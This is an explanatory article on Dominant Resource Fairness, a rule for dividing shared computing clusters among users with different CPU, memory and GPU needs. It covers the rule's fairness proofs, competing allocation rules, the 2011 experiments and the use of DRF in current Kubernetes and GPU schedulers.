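# Dominant Resource Fairness and the fair allocation of compute

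## How does Dominant Resource Fairness divide a cluster?

Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) is a rule for dividing a shared computer cluster among users who need different mixes of processors, memory and other resources. It extends max-min fairness, a much older rule, from a single resource to several. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed DRF at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). Their full paper appears in the proceedings of a USENIX networked systems conference, *Proceedings of NSDI ’11* (2011). In *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters* (2018), two of the rule's inventors, Stoica and Ghodsi, described it as the de facto scheduler in Hadoop and Mesos, two systems for running work across many machines. The problem it addresses comes up wherever people share scarce computing hardware, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that researchers use to train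 AI models.

### Clusters, tasks and demand vectors

A cluster is a group of machines that many people use at once, much like one large computer. A user submits a job, which usually consists of many tasks, each a program running on one machine. A task's demand vector lists how much of each resource it needs. For example, a task with the demand vector (1 CPU, 4 GB) needs one processor and four gigabytes of memory. A scheduler is the software that decides whose task starts next.

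The theory of DRF assumes that a user needs resources in fixed proportions, so extra units of one resource alone are worthless. Economists call these Leontief preferences. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) gives the example of a user whose task needs 2 CPUs and 1 GB of memory and who receives 5 CPUs and 1.8 GB. Memory limits this user to 1.8 tasks (the theory allows fractions of a task), which use only 3.6 of the 5 CPUs.

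Tasks need CPU and memory in different proportions, which complicates dividing a cluster fairly. The Berkeley group plotted the demands of tasks run in October 2010 on a 2,000-machine Hadoop cluster at Facebook. Most tasks were heavy on CPU, but some were heavy on memory, especially those that combine intermediate results.

### From one resource to several

Max-min fairness is enough to divide a single resource. It makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and gives nobody more than they ask for. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives the example of three users sharing some processors, one of whom wants only 20% of them. Equal thirds would leave part of that user's share idle, so that user gets 20% and the others get 40% each. Users can also have different weights. Two users with weights of 1 and 2 get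 one third and two thirds of the resource. With equal weights, each of n users is guaranteed 1/n of the resource if they want that much, whatever the others do, and nobody gains by overstating their needs.

Max-min fairness equalises a single quantity, so it doesn't determine how to divide a cluster with two resources. For example, a cluster might have 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory, shared by user A, whose tasks each need 1 CPU and 4 GB, and user B, whose tasks each need 3 CPUs and 1 GB. Equalising CPUs alone would give each user 4.5 CPUs, enough for 4.5 of A's tasks and 1.5 of B's, but those tasks need 19.5 GB in total. Equalising memory alone would give each user 9 GB, enough for nine of B's tasks, but those nine need 27 CPUs. Giving each user half of both resources is feasible, but A then runs 2.25 tasks and B runs 1.5, which leaves 2.25 CPUs and 7.5 GB idle.

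Schedulers of the time got around this by treating the cluster as if it had only one resource. Operators divided each machine into slots, which were fixed bundles of processor and memory. They ran at most one task in each slot and applied max-min fairness to the number of slots. Hadoop programs have a map phase, which processes pieces of the input separately, and a reduce phase, which combines the results. Venkataraman (2024), in *CS 744*, gives the example of a slot with 2 CPUs and 1 GB for a map task and one with 1 CPU and 2 GB for a reduce task.

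Slots fit real tasks badly. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) uses the example of a slot with 1 core and 2 GB of memory. A task that needs 1 core and 0.5 GB leaves 1.5 GB of its slot idle, and no other task may use it. A task that needs 4 GB exceeds the slot's memory. When enough tasks on one machine do that, the machine runs out of memory and spends its time moving data to and from disk, which is known as thrashing. According to the USENIX paper, most tasks on the Facebook cluster were too small or too large for their slot in at least one resource. Changing the number of slots per machine does not solve this, because larger slots waste more and tasks exceed smaller slots more often.

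### Four criteria for a fair rule

Rules that sound fair are easy to invent but hard to compare, so the Berkeley group began with properties that any good rule should have and looked for a rule that had them. They considered four of these properties the most important.

An allocation satisfies the sharing incentive if each of the n users does at least as well as they would with 1/n of every resource. Without it, a department that had paid for a tenth of the cluster might do better by taking its machines back. The criterion also protects users from one another, since none of them does worse than this however much the others demand. An allocation is envy-free if no user would do better with another user's share.

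An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The half-and-half split above is not Pareto efficient, because the idle 2.25 CPUs and 7.5 GB could hold another of A's tasks without reducing the number B can run.

A rule is strategyproof if no user can do better by misreporting what they need. Operators told the Berkeley group that users often try to manipulate schedulers. At Yahoo!, one Hadoop cluster had separate slots for map and reduce tasks. A user noticed that map slots were scarce and launched jobs as long reduce phases that also did the mapping work. A large search company offered dedicated machines to anyone who could guarantee high utilisation, and soon found that users were adding infinite loops to their code to keep the processors busy. These are anecdotes, with no count of how common such tricks were, but they show that a badly chosen rule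 can reward manipulation.

For a single resource, max-min fairness meets all four criteria. With several resources, two natural candidates each miss one.

### Two rivals and where they fail

The simplest way to handle several resources is to add up each user's shares of them and equalise the totals. This method, called asset fairness, treats 1% of the CPUs as worth the same as 1% of the memory. Ghodsi and colleagues test it on a cluster with 70 CPUs and 70 GB. User C runs tasks of (2 CPUs, 2 GB) and user D runs tasks of (1 CPU, 2 GB). Each of C's tasks uses 2/70 of the CPUs and 2/70 of the memory, 4/70 in all, and each of D's uses 3/70. D therefore gets four tasks for every three of C's, and memory runs out when C has 15 tasks and D has 20. C then holds 30 CPUs and 30 GB, about 43% of each.

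With half of the cluster, 35 CPUs and 35 GB, C could run 17.5 tasks. It runs fewer under asset fairness, which therefore violates the sharing incentive. This happens because C's tasks use both resources equally and so count heavily in the sum, even though only memory runs short. Asset fairness satisfies the sharing incentive for some mixes of users, but not all. With A and B on 9 CPUs and 18 GB, for example, it yields 2.52 and 2.16 tasks, more than the 2.25 and 1.5 of an equal split.

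Economists would rather use market prices to weigh the resources. In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI), everyone starts with the same endowment and trades at prices that match supply with demand. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, call it a classic solution to fair and efficient allocation and trace it to work by Foley in 1967 and Varian in 1974. For preferences of the kind assumed here, the equilibrium is the allocation that maximises the product of the users' utilities, so a scheduler can compute it directly without running a market.

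For A and B, that means choosing numbers of tasks a and b to maximise a × b, subject to a + 3b ≤ 9 for CPUs and 4a + b ≤ 18 for memory. The solution is a = 45/11 (about 4.1) and b = 18/11 (about 1.6), which uses all the CPUs and memory and gives B 55% of the CPUs and A 91% of the memory. CEEI is envy-free and Pareto efficient.

Suppose, however, that B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1. The memory limit becomes 4a + 2b ≤ 18, and the solution moves to a = 3.6 and b = 1.8. B now gets 60% of the CPUs and runs more tasks, but leaves half of its memory unused. A drops from 4.1 tasks to 3.6.

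B gains from the false report because it changes the market prices. If each user has a budget of 1 and reports honestly, the market clears at 1/5 per CPU and 1/90 per gigabyte. When B overstates its demand for memory, the price of memory rises to 1/36 per gigabyte and the price of a CPU falls to 1/6. B mainly buys CPUs, so B gains and A loses. The gain is larger in an example from the USENIX paper, where two users with demand vectors of (16, 1) and (1, 2) share 100 units each of two resources. By reporting (16, 8), the first user goes from 3.2 tasks to 4.2, while the second falls from about 48 to 33.

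### Equalising dominant shares

DRF compares users by one resource each instead of putting a common value on all resources. A user's dominant resource is the one for which their task needs the largest fraction of the cluster's supply, and their dominant share is the fraction of that supply they have received. On a cluster with 10 CPUs and 4 GB of memory, a user holding 2 CPUs and 1 GB has 20% of the CPUs and 25% of the memory, so their dominant resource is memory and their dominant share is 25%. DRF applies max-min fairness to these dominant shares, making the smallest as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

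In the earlier cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, each of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the CPUs and 4/18 = 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks takes 3/9 = 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPU. If A runs a tasks and B runs b tasks, their dominant shares are 2a/9 and b/3, which are equal when b = 2a/3. Substituting this into the CPU limit, a + 3b ≤ 9, gives 3a ≤ 9, so a can be at most 3. The memory limit, 4a + b ≤ 18, becomes 14a/3 ≤ 18, which would allow a to reach almost 3.9, so CPUs run out first. A therefore gets 3 tasks, with 3 CPUs and 12 GB, and B gets 2 tasks, with 6 CPUs and 2 GB. Both have a dominant share of 2/3.

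The rules compare as follows on this cluster.

| Rule | A's tasks | B's tasks | CPUs in use (of 9) | Memory in use (of 18 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2.25 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 10.5 |
| Asset fairness | 2.52 | 2.16 | 9 | 12.2 |
| CEEI | 4.09 | 1.64 | 9 | 18 |
| DRF | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |

Both users run more tasks under DRF than under an equal split. Neither would gain by swapping, because A could run only half a task with B's bundle, and B could run only one with A's. Four gigabytes stay idle, but the allocation is Pareto efficient because no further task of either kind can start without a CPU. B also no longer gains by lying about memory. If B claims 2 GB per task, CPU is still B's dominant resource and CPUs still run out first, so A still runs 3 tasks and B runs 2. Beyond this example, the Berkeley group proved that DRF always meets all four criteria under the assumptions of their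 model.

On C and D's cluster, DRF gives 17.5 tasks to each. That is exactly what C could run on half of the machines.

### The scheduling loop and the formula

A working scheduler does not solve equations. It keeps a running record of each user's dominant share and, whenever there is room, starts a task for the user whose share is smallest among those with work waiting. When a task finishes, its resources return to the pool and the scheduler chooses again. For A and B the loop runs like this:

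| Turn | Task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | 3/9 | 3 |
| 2 | A | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8 |
| 5 | A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 9 |

On the first turn both shares are zero, and the original description has no explicit rule for ties. Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, infers from the example that the user with the larger task goes first. Here, starting with A would lead to the same final allocation. If the scheduler keeps the shares in a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest entry, the time per decision grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. But the number of decisions grows with the number of tasks that fit in the cluster. Metin proposes computing each user's total number of tasks in advance and rounding it down. In tests with 1,000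 users and ten resources, this gave just under half of the users one task fewer than they would have received if tasks were assigned one at a time.

Parkes and colleagues reduce the whole rule to a formula. Write D_ir for the fraction of the cluster's resource r that one task of user i needs. Divide each user's fractions by the largest of them, so that the dominant resource gets the value 1, and call the results the normalised demands d_ir. If every user ends with the same dominant share x, then user i holds x · d_ir of resource r, and the holdings of each resource must not add up to more than 1. The largest x that satisfies this is

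x = 1 / max_r (Σ_i d_ir).

To find x, we add up the normalised demands for each resource and invert the largest total. A's normalised demands are 1/2 for CPU and 1 for memory, and B's are 1 and 1/6. The totals are 3/2 for CPU and 7/6 for memory. CPU has the larger total, so x = 2/3, as before.

The formula is complete only if every user needs some of every resource. Otherwise, one resource may run out while users who do not need it could still receive more of the others. DRF then stops increasing the allocations of users who need the exhausted resource and continues with the rest. In an extreme case, one of ten users needs only the first of two resources, and the other nine need only the second. The one user gets all of the first resource, and the other nine each get a ninth of the second.

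Weighted DRF divides each user's share of every resource by a weight before comparing users, so a user with twice the weight of another ends up with twice the dominant share.

All of this treats the cluster as a single pool, but real clusters consist of separate machines. Wang and colleagues split the 9 CPUs and 18 GB into one server with 1 CPU and 14 GB and another with 8 CPUs and 4 GB. Each server can fit only one of A's tasks, so A can run at most two of the three tasks that DRF allocates to it. The Berkeley group had already shown that if every machine is large enough for the largest task, a scheduler can place tasks so that the difference between any two users' allocations stays within one such task of the ideal. This pair of servers does not meet that condition, because the first has only one CPU and each of B's tasks needs three.

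### The 2011 experiments

The Berkeley group compared DRF with the kinds of scheduler then in use, but not with asset fairness or CEEI. The results therefore show what a scheduler gains by tracking both CPU and memory. The argument for equalising dominant shares in particular depends on the four criteria.

They built DRF into Mesos, their own software for sharing one cluster among several frameworks such as Hadoop, and ran it on 48 machines rented from Amazon's EC2 service. Each machine had 4 CPUs and 14 GB of memory. Two jobs ran for six minutes, and their demands changed every two minutes. At first, each task needed (1 CPU, 10 GB) in one job and (1 CPU, 1 GB) in the other. The first job held around 70% of the memory and the second around 75% of the CPUs, so both did better than they would have with half of the machines. When the demands changed to (2 CPUs, 4 GB) and (1 CPU, 3 GB), CPU became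 the dominant resource for both jobs, and each got about half of the CPUs. In the last two minutes, the demands were (1 CPU, 7 GB) and (1 CPU, 4 GB). Memory was now dominant for both jobs, but their shares were only roughly equal because of fragmentation. A 14 GB machine running one task of each kind has 3 GB left, which is too little for another task.

To compare DRF with slots, the group again used 48 machines, now with 8 CPUs and 6 GB available on each. Four users submitted jobs with small tasks (1 CPU, 0.5 GB), and four submitted jobs with large tasks (2 CPUs, 2 GB). Every job had 80 tasks, and users started a new job when one finished. Over ten minutes, DRF completed more jobs, and completed them faster, than slot scheduling at any setting from three to six slots per machine. With three slots, for example, a machine might run three small tasks and leave five of its eight CPUs idle. With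 four, it might take on four large tasks that need 8 GB when it has 6, and start thrashing. The group also tried max-min fairness on CPUs alone, which finished about as many small jobs as DRF but far fewer large ones, because it overcommitted memory on some machines.

The last test was a simulation based on one week of records from the 2,000-machine Facebook cluster. The group replayed the jobs on only 400 simulated machines, each with 16 cores, 32 GB of memory and 12 slots, so that users would have to compete for resources, since fairness hardly matters otherwise. They assumed that each task would run for the same time and use the same CPU and memory as in the records. Compared with Hadoop's slot-based fair scheduler, DRF used more of the cluster and shortened the average completion time of larger jobs by as much as 66%. The smallest jobs, which made up much of the workload, took about 3%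 longer. Higher utilization does little for a small job because it usually has a single phase, which ends when its slowest task ends, while a large job has many phases and can benefit in each.

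## Why can no user gain by lying, and what do the guarantees cost?

The proofs that DRF meets the four criteria are short, but they assume that users have Leontief preferences, can run fractions of a task, and each need some of every resource. Under these assumptions, every user ends with the same dominant share, x = 1 / max_r (Σ_i d_ir), and user i holds x · d_ir of resource r.

### The four proofs

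The sharing incentive holds because no normalised demand exceeds 1. The demands of n users for any one resource therefore add up to at most n, so each user's dominant share x is at least 1/n. Splitting every resource equally would give each user a dominant share of exactly 1/n, so no user does worse under DRF than under an equal split.

Pareto efficiency holds because some resource has run out and everybody needs it. To run more tasks, a user would need more of that resource, which would have to come from another user who is already using all of theirs.

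DRF is envy-free because each user holds a share x of their dominant resource, and nobody else holds more than x of any resource. Another user's allocation would therefore give them no more of the resource they need most.

To prove strategyproofness, suppose one user lies and the common dominant share changes from x to x′. If x′ is no larger than x, the liar receives a share of at most x′ of every resource, including their true dominant resource. Honesty would have given them a share of x of that resource, so they cannot run more tasks by lying. On the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, for example, user B might claim to need 12 GB per task instead of 1. The common share then falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and B gets 2.25 CPUs, enough for 0.75 tasks instead of 2.

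If x′ is larger than x, the other users get more of every resource they use, because their reports have not changed. This includes any resource that ran out when everyone was honest. Less of that resource is left for the liar, who needs it too and so runs fewer tasks. For example, suppose user A claims to need only 0.4 CPUs per task instead of 1. The common share rises to 5/6, and A's memory grows from 12 GB to 15 GB. But B now holds 7.5 of the 9 CPUs, and the remaining 1.5 are enough for A to run only 1.5 tasks, down from three.

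Ghodsi and colleagues point out that a scheduler can measure what users' tasks consume instead of relying on what users report. Strategyproofness is still useful then, because it removes the reward for padding a task with useless work.

### When some users do not need every resource

DRF treats a user who needs none of a resource very differently from one who needs a trace of it. Parkes and colleagues give an example with three users and two resources. One user needs the first resource and a trace of the second, and the other two need the second and a trace of the first. DRF gives each user about half of their dominant resource. If the traces are zero instead, the first user can keep receiving the first resource after the second runs out, and ends up with all of it. Dominant shares are then unequal, so a proof that relies on a single common share no longer works.

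Ghodsi and colleagues allowed for users who need none of some resource, but Parkes and colleagues consider the original proof of strategyproofness not rigorous enough to cover this case. Parkes and colleagues' version of the rule works in rounds, each ending when a resource runs out. To show that no user gains by lying, they compare a run with honest reports to one with false reports, up to the first round in which either run exhausts a resource that a liar needs. The two runs proceed in the same way before that round, and a longer form of the two-case argument completes the proof.

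The same proof covers users who own different fractions of each resource, such as a department that paid for 30% of the CPUs and 10% of the memory. It also covers coalitions: if several users lie together, at least one of them does not gain. But one user can lie to help another without losing anything. In one example, a user pretends to need a resource that a third user depends on. The resource runs out early, the third user has to stop, and the liar's friend takes what is left, raising the friend's share of their dominant resource from 1/2 to 2/3. The liar's own share stays at 1/3. This cannot happen if every user needs some of every resource.

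### The cost in social welfare

Social welfare is the sum of the dominant shares that users can use. This counts a user who uses all the memory the same as one who uses all the CPUs. That is a debatable way to compare people, but it gives a simple measure of how much welfare is lost by requiring fairness.

Suppose ten users share two resources. Eight of them need both equally, and the other two are specialists, one needing almost only the first resource and the other almost only the second. The normalised demands for each resource add up to about 9, so DRF gives everyone a dominant share of about 1/9, and social welfare is about 1.11. Giving each resource entirely to its specialist would raise social welfare to about 2, but the other eight users would get nothing. With m resources and m specialists, social welfare under DRF approaches 1 as the number of users who need everything equally grows,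 while the optimum is m.

Any rule that satisfies the sharing incentive has the same problem. In the example, it must give each of the eight users at least a tenth of both resources. That leaves at most a fifth of each resource for the specialists, so social welfare cannot exceed about 1.2. Parkes and colleagues make a similar argument about envy-free rules.

Strategyproofness provably leads to the same loss, even though it does not entitle anyone to a minimum amount. Suppose that all n users need every resource equally. At most √n of them can hold more than 1/√n of every resource, or the total would exceed the supply. If any of the others could get more than 1/√n of every resource by posing as a specialist, they would gain by lying, so a strategyproof rule has to prevent it. When n is large enough, a counting argument then shows that there is a case with m true specialists, one for each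 resource, in which the rule gives each of them at most 1/√n of some resource. Since even a specialist needs a little of every resource, this limits how many tasks they can run. Social welfare again stays near 1 when the optimum is near m.

Parkes and colleagues see these results as vindicating DRF, since a rule has to give up all three properties to guarantee more. Rules that give them up can also be easy to exploit. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a scheduler that tries to use as much of the cluster as possible. In one example, two users share 100 CPUs and 100 GB of memory, and each of their tasks needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. If one user claims to need 2 CPUs per task, the scheduler favours that user, because tasks like the ones claimed would use all the CPUs and memory.

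### Comparing DRF with the best fair allocation

If every rule with the sharing incentive can lose a factor of m, that measure does not distinguish good fair rules from bad ones. Bei, Li and Luo (2022) therefore proposed another benchmark, the fair-ratio, in *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*. It compares a rule's social welfare with the highest achieved by any allocation that satisfies the sharing incentive and envy-freeness, and takes the worst case over all possible demands. A ratio of 1 would be perfect. In the example with ten users, the best fair allocation reaches a social welfare of about 1.2, so DRF is only about 8% below it.

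DRF can do much worse than that, with a fair-ratio that approaches 2 when there are two resources. In the worst case, nearly everyone needs a lot of the first resource, while one user needs almost only the second. DRF raises all shares together and stops when the first resource runs out. A fair allocation could instead keep the others' shares at 1/n and give that one user most of the second resource. The others would not envy that user, who would have almost none of the first resource.

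The inventors of DRF conjectured that it was the only reasonable rule with both the sharing incentive and strategyproofness. But Bei and colleagues found other rules that meet all four criteria and have a better fair-ratio with two resources. The best of these ratios is about 1.27 when there are many users. Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, then reduced the ratio to at most 1 + 1/n, so the loss almost disappears with many users.

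Corrected Resource Balancing (CRB) first gives each of the n users a dominant share of 1/n. It then groups users by dominant resource and, within each group, starts by raising those who need the least of the other resource, since raising their shares uses up the least of it. CRB must also decide how far to raise each group, and choosing the levels that maximise social welfare would reward lying. For example, if two users have normalised demands of (1, 1/2) and (3/5, 1), the fair allocation with the highest welfare gives them dominant shares of 4/7 and 5/7. By reporting a demand of 3/5 instead of 1/2 for the second resource, the first user could increase their share to 5/8.

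CRB instead balances the total use of the two resources, but in each group it leaves out one raised user's use of their non-dominant resource, which removes the gain from lying. If it can't balance the totals this way, CRB raises only one group. In the example, it gives both users 5/8 whether or not the first user lies.

A case with three users shows where the extra welfare comes from. Their normalised demands are (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1).

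| Rule | First user | Second user | Third user | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| CRB | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.58 |
| Best fair allocation | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.61 |

The first user, who needs the most of both resources in total, falls back to the guaranteed third. CRB satisfies all four criteria, but someone who cares most about the worst-off user could still prefer DRF.

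Lou and Luo also proved that no rule meeting the four criteria can have a fair-ratio below 1 + 1/(9n + 6), so some loss is unavoidable. They tested CRB on CPU and memory demands from Google's clusters, using 1,000 random groups of users for each group size. On average, the best fair allocation achieved 1.1% more social welfare than CRB for groups of ten users and 0.2% more for groups of 100.

No such improvement is possible with three or more resources. Lou and Luo proved that every rule with the sharing incentive and strategyproofness has a fair-ratio of exactly m, even if the rule is randomized. Bei and colleagues had already shown this for rules that meet all four criteria when there are four or more resources, but for three resources they knew only that the best possible ratio was between 2 and 3. Fithian, Niazadeh and Nuti independently proved the three-resource case in a project that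 used AI to solve open problems in operations research. Lou and Luo also used AI, and the two proofs use essentially the same argument. These results concern the worst case, so another rule may still do better than DRF on ordinary workloads.

### Tasks that cannot be split

Users usually gain nothing from half a task. If they can run only whole tasks, the DRF formula still satisfies the sharing incentive, envy-freeness and strategyproofness, but it can waste resources. Suppose one user's tasks each need a tenth of a single resource and another's each need two fifths. The formula gives each user half. The second user can use only two fifths, which leaves a tenth unused, enough to run another of the first user's tasks.

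No other rule can meet all four criteria either. If two users each have a task that needs the whole cluster, an efficient rule must give everything to one of them, and the other will envy that user. Parkes and colleagues therefore relax envy-freeness to allow envy of up to one task. Under this weaker criterion, a user must not prefer another's allocation after the resources needed for one of the first user's own tasks are subtracted from it.

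Strategyproofness is still incompatible with efficiency and the sharing incentive together. Suppose two users each have tasks that need slightly more than half of the cluster, so only one task fits. The user who gets nothing can claim to need exactly half. The sharing incentive then requires the rule to give that user at least half of the cluster. The other user's task no longer fits, so an efficient rule also gives the liar the rest, and the liar can run their real task. A similar example shows that no rule can combine strategyproofness with efficiency and the relaxed form of envy-freeness.

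Parkes and colleagues chose to give up strategyproofness. Their rule, SequentialMinMax, hands out one task at a time, as DRF's scheduling loop does. DRF picks the user with the smallest dominant share before the new task, while SequentialMinMax picks the task that keeps the largest dominant share as small as possible afterwards. SequentialMinMax is Pareto efficient and satisfies the sharing incentive and the relaxed form of envy-freeness.

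For example, if one user's tasks each need 10% of a single resource and another's each need 60%, DRF's loop soon starts a large task, which leaves room for only four small ones. The first user could have run five with half of the cluster, so the loop violates the sharing incentive. SequentialMinMax starts small tasks until the large one no longer fits, and eventually runs ten of them. The second user runs nothing, but they couldn't have run a task with half of the cluster either. Such problems matter most when single tasks take up a large part of the cluster.

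### Demands that change and jobs that come and go

The proofs also assume that demands stay the same and that the scheduler divides the cluster once. A scheduler can rerun DRF whenever demands change, but DRF ignores what users received before. If one user leaves the cluster to a colleague all morning and both want all of it in the afternoon, each still gets half.

*Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) studies Dynamic DRF, a version that in each round makes users' total utilities so far as equal as possible. It is envy-free and Pareto efficient, but users can gain by asking for less than they need now to get priority later. With one resource, this can increase a user's total utility by at most half. With several resources, if everyone uses all of them, the gain is at most a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ depends on how the user's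 mix of resources compares with everyone else's. To gain, a user must know what the others will need in the future, and a wrong guess can leave them worse off. The sharing incentive also weakens, because a user who received a lot early on may later get very little. To limit this, the scheduler can reserve part of each user's equal share for them in every round.

Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness*, object to DRF more fundamentally. They argue that a rule should be judged by how quickly jobs finish, since jobs arrive at random and leave when they are done. They prefer proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the jobs' task numbers (or, equivalently, the sum of their logarithms) and so gives the same allocation as CEEI.

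In one of their simulations, each CPU-heavy job needed a fraction of the CPUs ten times as large as its fraction of the memory, and each memory-heavy job needed the reverse. When both kinds were equally common, proportional fairness finished jobs faster than DRF, especially on a busy cluster. When CPU-heavy jobs made up three quarters of the work, proportional fairness finished them about as fast as DRF did and finished the memory-heavy jobs much faster. Their analysis suggests that as the CPUs approach full load, memory-heavy jobs run about ten times as fast under proportional fairness as under DRF. DRF slows these jobs to keep dominant shares equal, even though they use little of the scarce CPU capacity.

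Proportional fairness is not strategyproof, but Bonald and Roberts argue that this hardly matters when jobs come and go. If two jobs have demands of (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2), the first can increase its tasks from 2/3 to 3/4 by claiming to need 2/3 of the first resource instead of 1/2. But if the second job's demand is (1, 1/3), the same lie reduces the first job's tasks from 4/5 to 3/4. They also simulated a permanent job with a choice of lies, each ideal against a particular number of competitors. None of the lies helped on average, because the number of competitors kept changing. This evidence is weaker for a small cluster with a few long jobs, where users may know exactly who else is running.

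When a job finishes under DRF, the total demand for each resource falls or stays the same, so the common share x cannot fall and no remaining user gets less. Ghodsi and colleagues note that under CEEI, one user's departure can leave another with less.

### Why adding resources can hurt a user

Under DRF, a user can end up running fewer tasks when the cluster grows. If the operator doubles the memory in A and B's cluster from 18 GB to 36 GB and keeps the 9 CPUs, each of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the memory instead of 2/9, and still takes 1/9 of the CPUs. A's dominant share now equals its share of the CPUs, as B's already did, so DRF gives each user half of the CPUs. A goes from 3 tasks to 4.5, but B drops from 2 to 1.5. Before the change, B could hold 2/3 of the CPUs because A matched that share with 2/3 of the memory and used only 1/3 of the CPUs.

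Economists call a rule resource monotonic if adding resources never makes anyone worse off. Ghodsi and colleagues state that no rule can combine this with the sharing incentive and Pareto efficiency, and A and B's cluster shows why. If the operator doubles the memory to 36 GB, half of the cluster would let A run 4.5 tasks, so the sharing incentive reserves 4.5 CPUs for A and B can run at most 1.5 tasks. If the operator instead keeps the memory at 18 GB and increases the CPUs to 54, half of the cluster would let B run nine tasks. Those tasks use 9 GB, which leaves A enough memory for at most 2.25 tasks.

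To ensure that neither expansion hurts anyone, a rule would have to give A at most 2.25 tasks and B at most 1.5 on the original cluster. Those are the amounts under an equal split, which leaves some CPUs and some memory idle and so is not Pareto efficient.

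## Does it work for GPUs shared by AI researchers?

A demand vector can include GPUs like any other resource. Suppose a research group has 96 GPUs and 1,536 CPU cores. One user runs model training tasks that each need 8 GPUs and 64 cores. Another runs simulation tasks that each need 1 GPU and 32 cores. A training task takes 1/12 of the GPUs and 1/24 of the cores, so the first user's dominant resource is GPUs. A simulation task takes 1/96 of the GPUs and 1/48 of the cores, so the second user's dominant resource is CPU cores.

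The two users' dominant shares are equal when four simulation tasks run for every training task. Those five tasks need 12 GPUs and 192 cores, and the cluster has room for exactly eight such sets. DRF therefore allocates enough for 8 training tasks and 32 simulation tasks, which gives each user a dominant share of 2/3. If each user had half of the cluster instead, they would run only 6 and 24 tasks, respectively.

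If a simulation task needs 8 cores instead of 32, GPUs become the dominant resource for both users. DRF then gives each of them 48 GPUs, just as a scheduler that counted only GPUs would. DRF differs from counting a single resource only when users have different dominant resources. This cluster has 16 cores per GPU, so that happens when some users' tasks need more than 16 cores per GPU and others' need fewer.

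Many training clusters may not meet this condition. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters for Deep Learning* (2020), Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues assumed that GPUs are the only dominant resource in deep learning. They suggested adding a rule like DRF if CPUs or the network also became bottlenecks.

### DRF in current schedulers

Several schedulers for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, use DRF, including Volcano. According to Volcano's *DRF* documentation, a plugin computes each job's dominant share and starts the jobs with the smallest shares first. It can also stop a running job to make room for one with a smaller share. The proofs about DRF concern users, but the plugin compares jobs, so someone might move ahead by splitting a large job into several small ones. Operators can counter this by giving weights to queues. Volcano's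 *Hierarchical Dominant Resource Fairness (HDRF)* design note describes a version of DRF that follows an organisation's hierarchy, such as teams within departments.

Kueue, another Kubernetes scheduler, gives each team's queue a quota and lets teams borrow what others leave unused. Red Hat's *Configuring fair sharing* says fair sharing applies only to this borrowable part. Under Kueue's *Fair Sharing*, a queue that borrows nothing has a dominant share of zero, and other queues cannot displace its work. A waiting job can displace a borrowing queue's job only if its own queue would still have the smaller dominant share. The displaced job then fails the same test, so two jobs cannot keep displacing each other. Kueue's developers have not yet proved this for nested groups of queues.

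NVIDIA's KAI Scheduler has a similar design. NVIDIA lists four settings for each queue: a guaranteed quota, a weight for sharing any surplus, an upper limit and a priority. The scheduler combines DRF with a mechanism for taking resources back from other queues.

In Kueue, administrators set the quotas and DRF divides only the capacity left over. It plays no part in deciding whether the quotas are fair, and it has nothing to divide when every team uses its full quota. Many clusters do not share the surplus at all. *DeepShare* (2026) describes fixed quotas as the common arrangement in shared GPU clusters and notes that they make it hard to lend idle GPUs to other teams.

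### Old and new GPUs

DRF assumes that each job needs resources in fixed proportions. This fails for GPUs of different generations because most jobs can run on either an older or a newer one, at different speeds. The speedup from a newer GPU also varies widely between jobs. Chaudhary and colleagues measured one small image model running only 1.25 times faster on NVIDIA's V100 than on the older K80, while a larger one ran 6.33 times faster.

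Suppose two researchers share ten old GPUs and ten new ones. The first researcher's job runs four times faster on a new GPU, and the second's runs 1.5 times faster. If both list only new GPUs in their demand vectors, DRF gives them five each and leaves the old ones idle. An equal split would also give each researcher five old GPUs, so both would do better than under DRF, which therefore violates the sharing incentive. *Fair allocation of heterogeneous and interchangeable resources* (2019) reports that DRF also fails to ensure Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness in such cases.

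An equal split is also inefficient. It is worth 5 + 4 × 5 = 25 old GPUs to the first researcher and 5 + 1.5 × 5 = 12.5 to the second. If the second trades 2.5 new GPUs for the first's five old ones, the totals rise to 30 and 13.75. Both would benefit from trading at any exchange rate between 1.5 and 4 old GPUs per new one.

Chaudhary and colleagues built a scheduler, Gandiva-fair, that makes such trades automatically. Each user starts with a fair share of every GPU generation, and the scheduler measures how fast their jobs run on each. A user could still manipulate these measurements by writing a job that deliberately slows down on old GPUs, making it appear to gain more from new ones. Gandiva-fair therefore uses a rule based on second-price auctions, in which the user with the largest speedup trades old GPUs for new ones at a rate equal to the second-largest speedup.

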